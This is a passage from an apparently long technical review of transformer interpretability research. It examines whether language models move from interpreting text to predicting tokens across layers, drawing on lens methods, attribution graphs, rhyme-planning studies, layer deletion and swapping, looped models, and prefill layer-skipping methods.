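| 41–70 | 50–88% | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | 88–100% | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how closely a state lines up with the vectors that the unembedding uses to score tokens:

(token energy)² = average squared cosine between the state and the token vectors / average squared cosine among the token vectors.

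When it is low, much of the state points in directions that hardly affect the scores. Wendler and colleagues propose that the model builds features of the input in the first phase, represents the concept of a flower in the second, and expresses that concept in the required language in the third.

The late change is better supported than the boundary at 50 per cent, because token energy rose at the same depth as the switch to Chinese. It is also close to the late boundaries that other researchers found in other models. The boundary at 50 per cent relies on the logit lens, which may fail to read a prediction in the lower half of the model. A tuned lens would not have helped, since it would learn to turn the English-like states into the Chinese output and so hide the middle phase.

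Wendler and colleagues argue that the model works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because nearly 90 per cent of its training text was English. They reject the idea that the model translates into English first, because so much of the middle-layer state is unrelated to any token.

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, also suggests that it uses shared concepts across languages rather than translating into English. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the model with attribution graphs, which map the steps between one prompt and one output. To build these graphs, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, consisting of 30 million "features" that each respond to something fairly specific, such as the word "rabbit" or the idea of an opposite. A graph shows how much each active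 feature raises or lowers the others and the output. The researchers then removed the weak links, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the result by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

The method has serious limits. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, and the method takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their graphs are evidence that the model uses a mechanism on some prompts, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

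The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness were active in early layers at the word itself, and features for "opposite" were active in middle layers at the prompt's last position. Most of these features were the same in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The shared features had stronger direct links to English output words, but English seems to be the default language for output more than the language of the computation.

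In translated paragraphs, the features shared by two languages were also most common in the middle layers, while those near the input and output were more specific to one language. This supports the view that the stages differ in format and occur in order. But the features representing the answer's language were already active at the last position in the first few layers, and changing them changed the language of the answer. The model therefore represents the output language long before it determines the content of the answer.

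### Recalling a fact

In 2023, Geva and colleagues proposed an influential account of how a model completes a sentence like "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the early and middle layers, the model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token, a process they called subject enrichment. Later, attention at the last position of the prompt extracts the attribute that completes the sentence. Feucht and colleagues explain that the subject's last token matters because, at "Space", the text could still be about the Space Needle, *Space Jam* or a space station.

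Later work suggests that several routes to the answer can run at once, so it is too simple to place interpretation mostly at the name and prediction mostly at the end of the prompt, as this account does. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In their graph, one route ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two routes combined to produce "Austin". A direct link also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

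Experiments on the model itself confirmed the main routes. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those that promote capitals but hardly affected the "Texas" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

Working out which state contains Dallas is interpretation, while preparing to name a capital is a form of prediction, and the model can do either without the other. This is some evidence, at least on this prompt, that separate parts handle the two jobs, but not that one job finishes before the other starts.

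The order of the layers still matters for the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues cite research in which models failed two-step questions because the second step happened in later layers that lacked the machinery for it, even though earlier layers had the necessary knowledge.

The model may also form the answer before the last position. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", although the next word is "is". A next-token lens could easily miss "Austin" there, as with "basketball" at "Jordan".

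### Planning ahead

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a model represents a later word, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word. Being able to read a future word with a probe isn't enough to establish either kind of planning. For example, if a model is writing out 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict numbers far ahead even though the model doesn't need to plan.

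The best-known example of both comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". When they activated features for a planned word in 25 other poems, the line ended in that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

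The line break itself needs very little interpretation. At that position, the model's layers collect the sound of the previous word and prepare a word that the model will output several tokens later, a clear case of pre-caching. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Most open models seem to do this differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied the hidden state at one layer and position from a poem with a different rhyme and checked whether the second line switched to that rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, copying the state at the last word of the first line switched the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, copying the state at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of cases. Five attention heads, which read the rhyming word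 from the line break, accounted for about 90 per cent of this effect. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used five pairs of poems, but the shift from the last word to the line break was consistent.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, only the last word mattered, and copying it worked throughout the layers. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but the models did not appear to use that information.

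Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a similar conclusion by adding a vector for a new rhyme in 23 open models. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, while adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 read the rhyme from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but affected the output mainly near the end of the second line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turned what the heads had copied into scores for particular words. In four example poems, copying the output of these two heads alone reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the added vector's effect. Together, these heads and MLPs come close to a late predictive stage, although the plan they use was formed in lower layers at an earlier position.

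These studies disagree about how common planning is. Maar and colleagues found signs of it in every model they tested, down to 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters often identified a rhyme in advance, but the rhyme did not shape the rest of the line. The studies may disagree partly because Maar and colleagues mostly tested for a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen tested for particular words. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also tested lines that models wrote without any intervention. When they removed the first line, models still completed these lines with the original rhyme more often than chance.

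Hanna and Ameisen found short-range planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B activated features for "accountant", and these made it output "an" rather than "a". Switching the features off made "an" less likely. At a single position, the "accountant" features represent what the description means, predict the word after next and help determine the next word. As with "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpretation and prediction are not separate stages here.

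Planning also varies within a single text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, when writing short programs, Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising even from one token to the next.

### Different positions, different work

In all four mechanisms, what the model does depends on the position in the text as well as the layer. The model combines the pieces of a word at the last piece, gathers facts at the end of a name, and may choose a rhyme at a line break. Lindsey and colleagues saw this pattern in their graphs, where the last position usually had important features in every layer, while earlier positions had them only in the lower layers. Much of the model's interpretation therefore seems to happen in the lower layers at earlier positions, and the last position then collects the results. The pattern has exceptions, such as the two large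 models in which the rhyming word mattered at every depth.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to guess the heights of random people in a comma-separated sequence. They then fitted regressions to predict current and future numbers from the hidden states at the numbers and at the commas. At the numbers, the early and middle layers mainly reflected the current number and the later layers reflected future ones. At the commas, the hidden states contained information about future numbers from the early layers onward.

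We would expect this if a comma needs hardly any interpretation, because the model could then start on the next number almost at once. It is less clear that the models were planning. They always chose their most probable number, and if this led to a regular pattern, as in the 0, 2, 4, 6 example, future numbers would be predictable without a plan. Yan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which later tokens were easiest to read in the early and middle layers, and the immediate next token only at the top. The order in which current and future tokens appear may therefore depend on the position and the task.

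Punctuation has a special role in some models but not others. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models to answer short logic questions and then set the states at chosen positions to zero, one layer at a time. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in the lowest layers and the question mark in the highest, and Chauhan and colleagues suspect that information passes from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. But the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, so it may matter partly because the model gives its answer at that position.

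Averaging over positions can hide abrupt switches between stages. Suppose a model with 32 layers switches from interpretation to prediction at layer 4 for commas, layer 12 for common words and layer 24 for the last pieces of rare words. Averaged over a text, its predictions would improve in small steps. With more kinds of token, the improvement would look smooth, like iterative refinement, even though the model's guess changed abruptly at each position. The smooth curves from lenses are therefore weaker evidence against stages than they appear. Gupta and colleagues partly avoided this problem by plotting function words and content words separately, but they grouped positions by the word the model was about to predict. Grouping them by the token the model had just read would show more directly how many layers interpretation takes.

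## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Tracing a mechanism shows in detail how a model handles a few prompts. Deleting or moving a whole layer is much cruder, but researchers can do it on any text, and it directly tests whether the model's predictions depend on that layer and on its position.

### Two interventions

Lad and colleagues intervened on 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer below to the layer above, or swapped two neighbouring layers, for example by running them in the order 1-2-4-3-5. Without retraining the models, they compared the altered model's next-token probabilities with the intact model's on a million tokens of varied text.

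Deleting or swapping layers did little harm in most of the network. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original top predictions, and deeper models were more robust. The first layer was the clear exception. Deleting it or swapping it with the second made the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similarly severe effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

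One layer is 8 per cent of the smallest GPT-2 and 2 per cent of the largest, which partly explains these results. Lad and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and so probably encourages redundancy.

They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because without it the later layers receive states unlike any in training. Deleting it may also do harm that has little to do with interpreting text. In Llama 3 8B, for example, deleting it would remove the source of the attention sinks that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, and so disturb attention throughout the network.

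### The four proposed stages

From these interventions and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Depth | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping is catastrophic; attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Builds features of the text from its context | Probes improve while next-token guesses hardly do; attention contributes a lot |
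| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns the features into likely next tokens | MLPs contribute more; "prediction neurons" appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes features that no longer help | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

The first two would form an interpretive stage and the last two a predictive one. "Ensembling" means that many components each adjust the scores, so losing one rarely changes the result.

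The best evidence that models interpret their input before predicting the next token is that the word-sense probe peaked around the middle layers in all the model families, while the logit lens showed little movement towards the final prediction before then. But the tuned lens shows some progress in the lower half of the layers, so predictions may begin to form earlier and only become readable in the output format around the midpoint.

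It is also hard to tell where the first stage ends. Deleting a layer is catastrophic only if it is the first, but Busigin and Pinter found that joining word pieces takes at least five layers in models that encode position as GPT-2 does. How much damage deleting a layer does therefore doesn't show how long the model keeps joining word pieces.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can occur within one layer. Their stages also describe averages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

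### Prediction and suppression neurons

An MLP neuron adds its output weight vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The cosine similarity between this vector and each token's unembedding vector shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by how these similarities are distributed over the vocabulary.

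A neuron that promotes only years has large positive cosines with a few tokens and values near zero with the rest. Its distribution has high kurtosis and positive skew, where

skew = average of (cosine − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, and a neuron has a cosine of 0.5 with one of them and zero with the others. The skew of these cosines is 9.8, so it is a prediction neuron. If the one nonzero cosine is −0.5 instead, the kurtosis is just as high but the skew is −9.8, so it is a suppression neuron. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 medium lowers the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis.

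Lad and colleagues counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons at every layer. Prediction neurons became common from about the midpoint of the network and peaked at about 85 per cent of its depth. Near the top, their number fell and the number of suppression neurons rose sharply. This is evidence of separate parts, since the upper layers contain many neurons of a kind that is rare in the lower layers.

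However, the classification shares a weakness with the logit lens, because it counts only neurons that write in the format of the output. It would miss a lower neuron that promotes a token through the layers above it, even though Chang and Bergen found that weights in the first layer's MLP matter a great deal for simple predictions.

Lad and colleagues tested the last stage by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row (for example, 5-5-6-6-7-7). Repeating layers from the upper half made the final prediction more certain than in the intact model. Repeating layers at about 80 to 90 per cent depth also improved performance on benchmarks.

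"Sharpening" may still be too narrow a name. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) found that, on exam questions, the upper layers correct the model's confidence after its answer is settled, which can mean lowering that confidence. The published version of Lad and colleagues' study, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the stage "residual calibration" instead.

### What swapping can show

Suppose layer A adds a(h) to the hidden states h, and layer B adds b(h). Running A first gives

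h + a(h) + b(h + a(h)),

and running B first gives

h + b(h) + a(h + b(h)).

If neither layer's output depends much on whether the other has already run, the two results are nearly equal. But deleting A removes a(h) entirely. This would explain why swaps do less harm than deletions, and the explanation applies to any network in which neighbouring layers depend only weakly on each other.

The tolerance of swaps is therefore evidence against a strict pipeline, in which each layer depends on the finished output of the one below. It does not distinguish gradual refinement from broad stages, because swapping adjacent layers within a stage could also do little harm. A better test would swap distant layers, such as layers 8 and 24 of 32. If the network has stages, this should do much more harm than swapping two layers the same distance apart within one stage.

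Adjacent layers on either side of a boundary between stages should also be harder to swap, but Lad and colleagues describe damage concentrated at the ends of the network, with no peak at the midpoint. The damage alone suggests a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The evidence for a boundary between feature engineering and prediction comes from the other measurements.

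One experiment compared what a layer adds to the residual stream before and after a swap, in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the lower half of the network, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own usual output, as one would expect if successive layers refine the same representation. In the upper half, MLPs mostly kept their usual output, which was nearly perpendicular to that of their neighbours.

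This suggests that the lower half refines features gradually and the upper half does more specialised work, so each view may be right about part of the network. The results for attention heads were less consistent, as their outputs in the upper half became less alike in Pythia and more alike in GPT-2.

### Layers that run in a loop

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before they produce a prediction. Some also have a "prelude" of layers that runs once before the loop and a "coda" that runs once after it. If the stages depended on how much computation the model had already done, a looped model would interpret its input in the early passes and predict the next token in the late ones. If the stages depend on the layers' weights, both should recur in each pass.

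Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested this mainly with a score for how widely attention spreads:

mixing score = average over positions i ≥ 2 of (entropy of the attention weights at i / ln i).

The score is 0 when every position attends to a single token and 1 when attention spreads evenly over all available tokens. They compared how the score changed across the layers in each pass with how it changed across an ordinary, unlooped model:

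| Looped model | Layers in prelude, loop and coda | Correlation with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | −0.24 |

The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retrofitted model started from the same ordinary Llama model it was compared with. Parcae gives better evidence, because it was trained from scratch and compared with a one-pass version of itself. Both correlations, though, also cover the prelude and coda, which do not repeat.

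The stages of interpretation and prediction repeat most clearly in Ouro, which has no coda. Within its later passes through the loop, the logit lens's accuracy fell and then rose. The loop's lower layers therefore seem to convert the state out of the output format, and the upper layers seem to convert it back. In the other models, most prediction and suppression neurons are in the coda, so the last step of prediction mostly happens only once.

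Ouro's training may explain this, because it adds up losses from several passes and so rewards the model for predicting the next token before the last pass. Blayney and colleagues also trained small looped models with a loss only on the final output, and take the results as further evidence that stages can arise without special training. Ouro's developers made a larger version with a 48-layer loop by duplicating the original 24 layers. Each half of the new loop resembles a whole ordinary model, which suggests that a layer's stage depends on its weights.

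Next-token training does not always produce these attention patterns. Huginn lacks them, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the states with very large norms that drive attention sinks. When they removed the source of such states from the retrofitted Llama, its attention no longer followed the ordinary pattern either.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn more closely on arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2. They read the states both with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the model's two coda layers. The readings alternated sharply within each pass:

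| Layer of the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly numbers | General words such as "answer" |
| Fourth | Unrelated words | Almost entirely numbers |

The fourth layer feeds both the next pass and the coda, which may be why its format differs. The difference between neighbouring layers recurs in every pass and doesn't mark a change from interpretation to prediction. With either lens, the rank of the final answer jumped up and down across layers instead of improving smoothly.

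Lu and colleagues also looked for step-by-step reasoning across passes. For 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, they tracked the final answer and an intermediate result, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. Both rose quickly in the rankings during the first few passes, with the final answer ahead, so there was little sign that the model worked out the intermediate result first. The lenses could have missed a less direct form of reasoning. But additional passes also did little for accuracy on school mathematics problems when the model had to answer immediately, raising it from 3.1 per cent with 4 passes to 4.9 per cent with 32. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was at least 24.9 per cent.

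### Harder questions

An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, but the depth at which a prediction forms could still depend on how much the model has to work out. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories about family relations. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so "Elizabeth is Michael's" should continue with "daughter". The longest stories in the main test had ten steps.

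In pretrained models from several families, the logit lens gave words for family relations a high total probability from around two-thirds depth. This shows that the models had identified the right kind of answer by then, though not necessarily the right word. In most smaller models, the correct word began to gain probability at the same layer regardless of story length. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this began several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The layer where prediction starts can therefore depend on the difficulty of the question, which is another reason a sharp boundary can be hidden in averages.

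The probability of family words then dipped in the last layers of almost all the models, and uncertainty rose again, which fits "calibration" better than "sharpening". In Phi-4-Reasoning, the top guess was correct for up to 50 per cent of ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10 per cent at the output. The prompt may have caused part of this drop, because it did not use the format from that model's later training.

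Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, computing the loss only on the answer. Some runs used LoRA to make limited changes to the attention weights, and others changed every weight. With LoRA, family words became readable at about the same depth as before. With full fine-tuning, they became readable in much earlier layers, especially in larger models, and correct answers emerged in later layers for harder questions than for easy ones.

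The fully fine-tuned models also moved information between words at all depths, whereas the LoRA models kept an early phase without this movement. A transformer can therefore do without the usual early stage on a narrow task, although the fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability to model language. Curth and colleagues suggest that general language modelling reserves the early layers for joining tokens. This is plausible, but both methods used the same loss, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when all the weights can change.

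### How much computation a prediction needs

Deleting whole layers cannot show how much of each layer a prediction uses. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) divided the computation into much smaller pieces called edges. An edge is one attention head's contribution from one position to another, one MLP's output at one position, or one step of the residual stream. A text of 100 tokens produces about 5 million edges in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer.

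Their method starts from the final state at the last position and works backwards. At each step it adds the available edge that makes up the largest share of the vector it feeds into. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and measured the error as

½ × sum over tokens of |p − q|,

where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the reduced model's. They did this for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on several thousand short passages from Wikipedia.

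About 0.1 per cent of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. Beyond that, each added edge helped little. In Qwen3 14B, the early and early-middle layers supplied about 80 per cent of the edges in the smallest sufficient set, and later layers contributed more as the set grew. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that a small early core makes a rough prediction, which later layers refine. They connect this with a finding by Csordás and colleagues that skipping the upper half of the layers has little effect on how a model represents later tokens.

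The result is consistent with the model guessing early and then refining the guess, but it does not show that the early layers make the prediction by themselves. The small set still includes some edges in later layers, and the many early edges may supply an interpretation of the text that those later edges turn into a prediction. The selection method may also favour early layers, because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of the same size makes up a smaller share of the state in later layers.

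The result depends heavily on how edges are selected. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, selected them by their absolute size. The error then fell roughly in proportion to the number of edges, without distinct phases, and OLMo 2 7B needed about 30 per cent of its edges to recover the most likely token. This does not contradict the later finding that fewer edges can suffice, because one method's failure to find a small set does not show that none exists. But a different search might find an equally small set with more of its edges in later layers, so the evidence about depth is weaker than the evidence about how many edges are needed.

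In the newer study, Kervadec and colleagues also found that the amount of computation varied with the prediction. Models tended to need more edges when they were less certain of the next token (average correlation of 0.22) and fewer when the most likely token was a common word (correlations of −0.22 to −0.45). The early core may therefore be enough mainly for predictions that require little interpretation.

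## Skipping the upper layers for prompt tokens

A model's next-token predictions inside a prompt are unnecessary because the next token is already there. If the upper layers only turned a finished representation of the text into next-token scores, prompt tokens could skip them and the answer would hardly change. The answer should get worse if those layers still compute information that later tokens need. Skipping the upper layers for prompt tokens tests for separation in causal role more cleanly than deleting a whole layer, which also removes that layer at the position where the model makes its prediction. The gradient argument shows that later tokens cannot use the last layer's output at a prompt token, but it does not show how many layers below that one prompt tokens could also skip.

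### One layer at a time

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran a version of this test on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten school mathematics problems. They picked a position in the text at random, skipped one layer at that position and all earlier ones, and looked at the positions after it. For each higher layer they computed

relative change = |usual update − update after the skip| / |usual update|,

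where the update is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The result is 0 if the layer's work on later tokens does not depend on the skipped layer's work on earlier ones.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Skipping one in the first half had a much larger effect. But when the researchers skipped a layer at every position, including the one making the prediction, layers in the second half mattered about as much to the output as those in the first. The upper half therefore contributes to the current prediction but has little effect on later tokens. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the effect on later tokens faded.

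Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all positions and problems, so a rare but strong dependence should have shown up. Skipping a single layer could still miss work that several layers share. Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem by replacing one token's state after a given layer with an average state, which removes most of what higher layers could read from that token. They ran it on single prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic prompt, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, but mattered very little after that. The result was less clear for a question that required two steps of recall, although tokens again seemed to matter little in the second half of the network.

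*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier works for the idea that attention in upper layers gathers less new information from the prompt than attention in lower layers. One of them is *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024).

### Prompts and the cache

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the whole prompt through its layers and stores the keys and values that each layer computes for each token in a cache. In decode, it generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to this cache. For a prompt of about 128,000 tokens, the cache of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GiB of memory, and in tests by Oh and colleagues the first token of the answer took 23 seconds to appear. Engineers have therefore tried to keep prompt tokens out of the upper layers, and their results are also evidence about what those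 layers do.

Some methods fill the upper layers' cache without fully running those layers. In *SwiftKV* (2025), Qiao, Yao and colleagues compute the later keys and values from an earlier layer's output, and train the projections that produce them to imitate the original model. Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, train nothing. They run the unmodified model over sample text once and fit a linear map for each upper layer ℓ,

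predicted input to layer ℓ = A(ℓ) × state at the cut-off + b(ℓ),

from which the layer computes keys and values as usual. This is the same kind of correction that the tuned lens uses, except that it aims at the input to a later layer instead of the final prediction. The last few thousand prompt tokens still run through every layer.

Other methods leave most prompt tokens out of the upper layers' cache. *FastKV* (Jo, Song and colleagues, 2025) lets a fifth of the tokens continue past the cut-off, mainly those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. It also requires no training. *TokenGate* (Patel, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose the tokens and fine-tunes the language model along with it for each task. SPEED, by Oh and colleagues, is the strictest. It lets only the marker at the beginning of the text continue past the cut-off, and fine-tunes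 the model under this restriction. With all five methods, generated tokens still pass through every layer.

| Method | Model and cut-off | Retrained? | Overall quality | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftKV | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 of 32 | Yes | Loss on long documents rises by 0.095 nats | Tokens that depend on distant text (loss rises by 0.568) |
| RidgeFill | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 of 32 | No | Loss on long documents rises by 0.085 nats | Tokens that depend on distant text (loss rises by 0.339) |
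| FastKV | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 of 32 | No | Average on long-text tasks falls from 50.1 to 49.0 | Summarising (29.2 to 26.0) |
| SPEED | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 of 32 | Yes | Average on 11 benchmark scores falls from 51.4 to 51.2 | Following instructions (36.1 to 33.9) |
| TokenGate | Qwen3 1.7B, second of 28 layers | Yes | No loss if enough tokens continue | Summaries, and questions that combine several passages |

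The SwiftKV figures come from Johnston and Smith, who tested the released SwiftKV model alongside their own method. Their overall loss excludes tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the document. Tokens "depend on distant text" if their loss rises by more than 2 nats when the model's context is limited to the last 4,096 tokens.

Skipping layers explains only a small part of FastKV's loss. The method also discards four-fifths of the cached keys and values, and SnapKV, an earlier method that only compresses the cache, scored 49.4 overall and 26.8 on summarising. When both methods discarded nine-tenths of the cache, FastKV scored 75.6 on a set of harder long-text tests, slightly above SnapKV's 73.6 but well below the unmodified model's 86.0.

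The average scores can hide damage to tasks that need the whole prompt. Johnston and Smith also applied RidgeFill to Qwen3.8 27B, with a cut-off at layer 16 of 64. Accuracy fell most on a task that involves finding the most common words in a long list, from 82 to 68.5 per cent with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The test had only 20 items, so the drop could be due to chance, but small errors across thousands of tokens could plausibly add up in such a task.

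To estimate how much computation these methods save, suppose that all layers cost the same. If every prompt token runs through S of the L layers, and the last T of the N prompt tokens run through all of them, then

share of prefill computation left = S/L + (1 − S/L) × T/N.

For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 48 layers, Johnston and Smith put the cut-off at layer 24 and ran the last 2,048 tokens through every layer. With a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the share of prefill computation left is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0625, or 53 per cent, so prefill could be at most 1.88 times as fast. The measured speed-up was 1.60, partly because the formula leaves out the computation needed to apply the linear maps. Accuracy at finding facts hidden in long prompts fell from 100 to 99.8 per cent.

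### How low the cut-off can go

If the upper layers served only the current prediction above some depth, a cut-off above that depth should cost almost nothing and a lower one should cost much more. SPEED shows roughly this pattern:

| Layers that prompt tokens run (of 32) | Average score | Reading comprehension (DROP) | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 74.6 |
| 28 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 75.2 |
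| 24 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 75.4 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 75.5 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 35.9 | 71.0 |

Oh and colleagues offer an explanation based on how generated tokens attend to the prompt in the ordinary model. For most kinds of task, this attention was most selective around layers 13 to 15. A cut-off at layer 16 comes just after those layers, while one at layer 24 comes well after them. For code, attention was most selective at layer 3, which may be why performance on code dropped so little. These are correlations, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, but they fit the idea that the model collects the information it needs from the prompt in the middle layers.

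Jo and colleagues found a related change in the same model. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, they listed the 512 tokens that received the most attention at each layer. The list changed quickly from one layer to the next up to about layer 15, and stayed much the same above that. The results were considerably worse when they used an earlier layer to choose which tokens may continue.

RidgeFill shows an even sharper change in Llama 3.1 8B. The added loss on long documents was 1.006 nats with a cut-off at layer 12, 0.085 at layer 16 and 0.030 at layer 20. This drop seems to reflect errors in the predicted keys at layer 12 rather than the end of interpretation between layers 12 and 16. When Johnston and Smith replaced only the predicted keys with exact ones at layer 12, 97 per cent of the added loss disappeared. Correcting just the size of the keys removed half of it. Llama 3.1 does not normalise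 its keys, so an error in their size directly changes how much attention a token receives. Qwen3 8B normalises its keys, and its added loss stayed below 0.05 nats at every cut-off from a quarter to five-eighths of the way through the network.

The average is small, but with a cut-off at layer 13 of 36, Qwen3 8B's loss on tokens that depend on distant text still rose by 1.43 nats. The evidence for a change near the middle of the network is fairly good for Llama 3.1, where several methods agree, but the exact depth depends on the task and on what the researchers measure.

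### What upper layers still read from the prompt

The upper layers' cache can be approximated, but it still holds information the models use. Johnston and Smith tested this by leaving out the upper layers' keys and values for all but the last 4,096 prompt tokens. With a cut-off a little over a third of the way through the network, the three models they tested found none of the facts hidden earlier in the prompt. When the linear maps supplied the missing keys and values, the models found 61 to 94 per cent of the facts.

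The complete failure is hard to interpret because it has at least two possible causes. In Llama, the cut-off at layer 12 comes just before the layers where generated tokens attend most selectively to the prompt, so it may have removed the prompt information before those tokens could read it. An empty cache also lacks the first token, which many attention heads use as an attention sink. In SPEED, keeping this token in the upper layers raised the average score from 49.1 to 51.2 at the layer-24 cut-off. The missing sink may also partly explain why an empty cache above layer 20 raised Llama's loss by 1.225 nats, compared with 0.030 when the maps filled the cache.

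Still, these results suggest that ordinary models attend to the prompt in their upper layers, but that most of the information they use there is already present in the state at the cut-off. A single linear map can recover it without the attention and MLP computations in between. If the upper layers were still producing much new information about the prompt for later tokens, the map should do worse.

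Johnston and Smith also tested POP, an even simpler method that skips the last third of the layers and computes their keys and values directly from the state at the cut-off. Qwen3 8B retrieved as many hidden facts as before (98.7 per cent), while Llama 3.1 8B retrieved 94.1 per cent instead of 99.8. Since the projections in the top layers can use a state from two-thirds depth almost directly, the parts of the state that later tokens attend to seem to change little over those layers. The late change of format that lenses detect must then mostly affect other parts of the state, presumably those that carry the prediction.

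### What retraining can change

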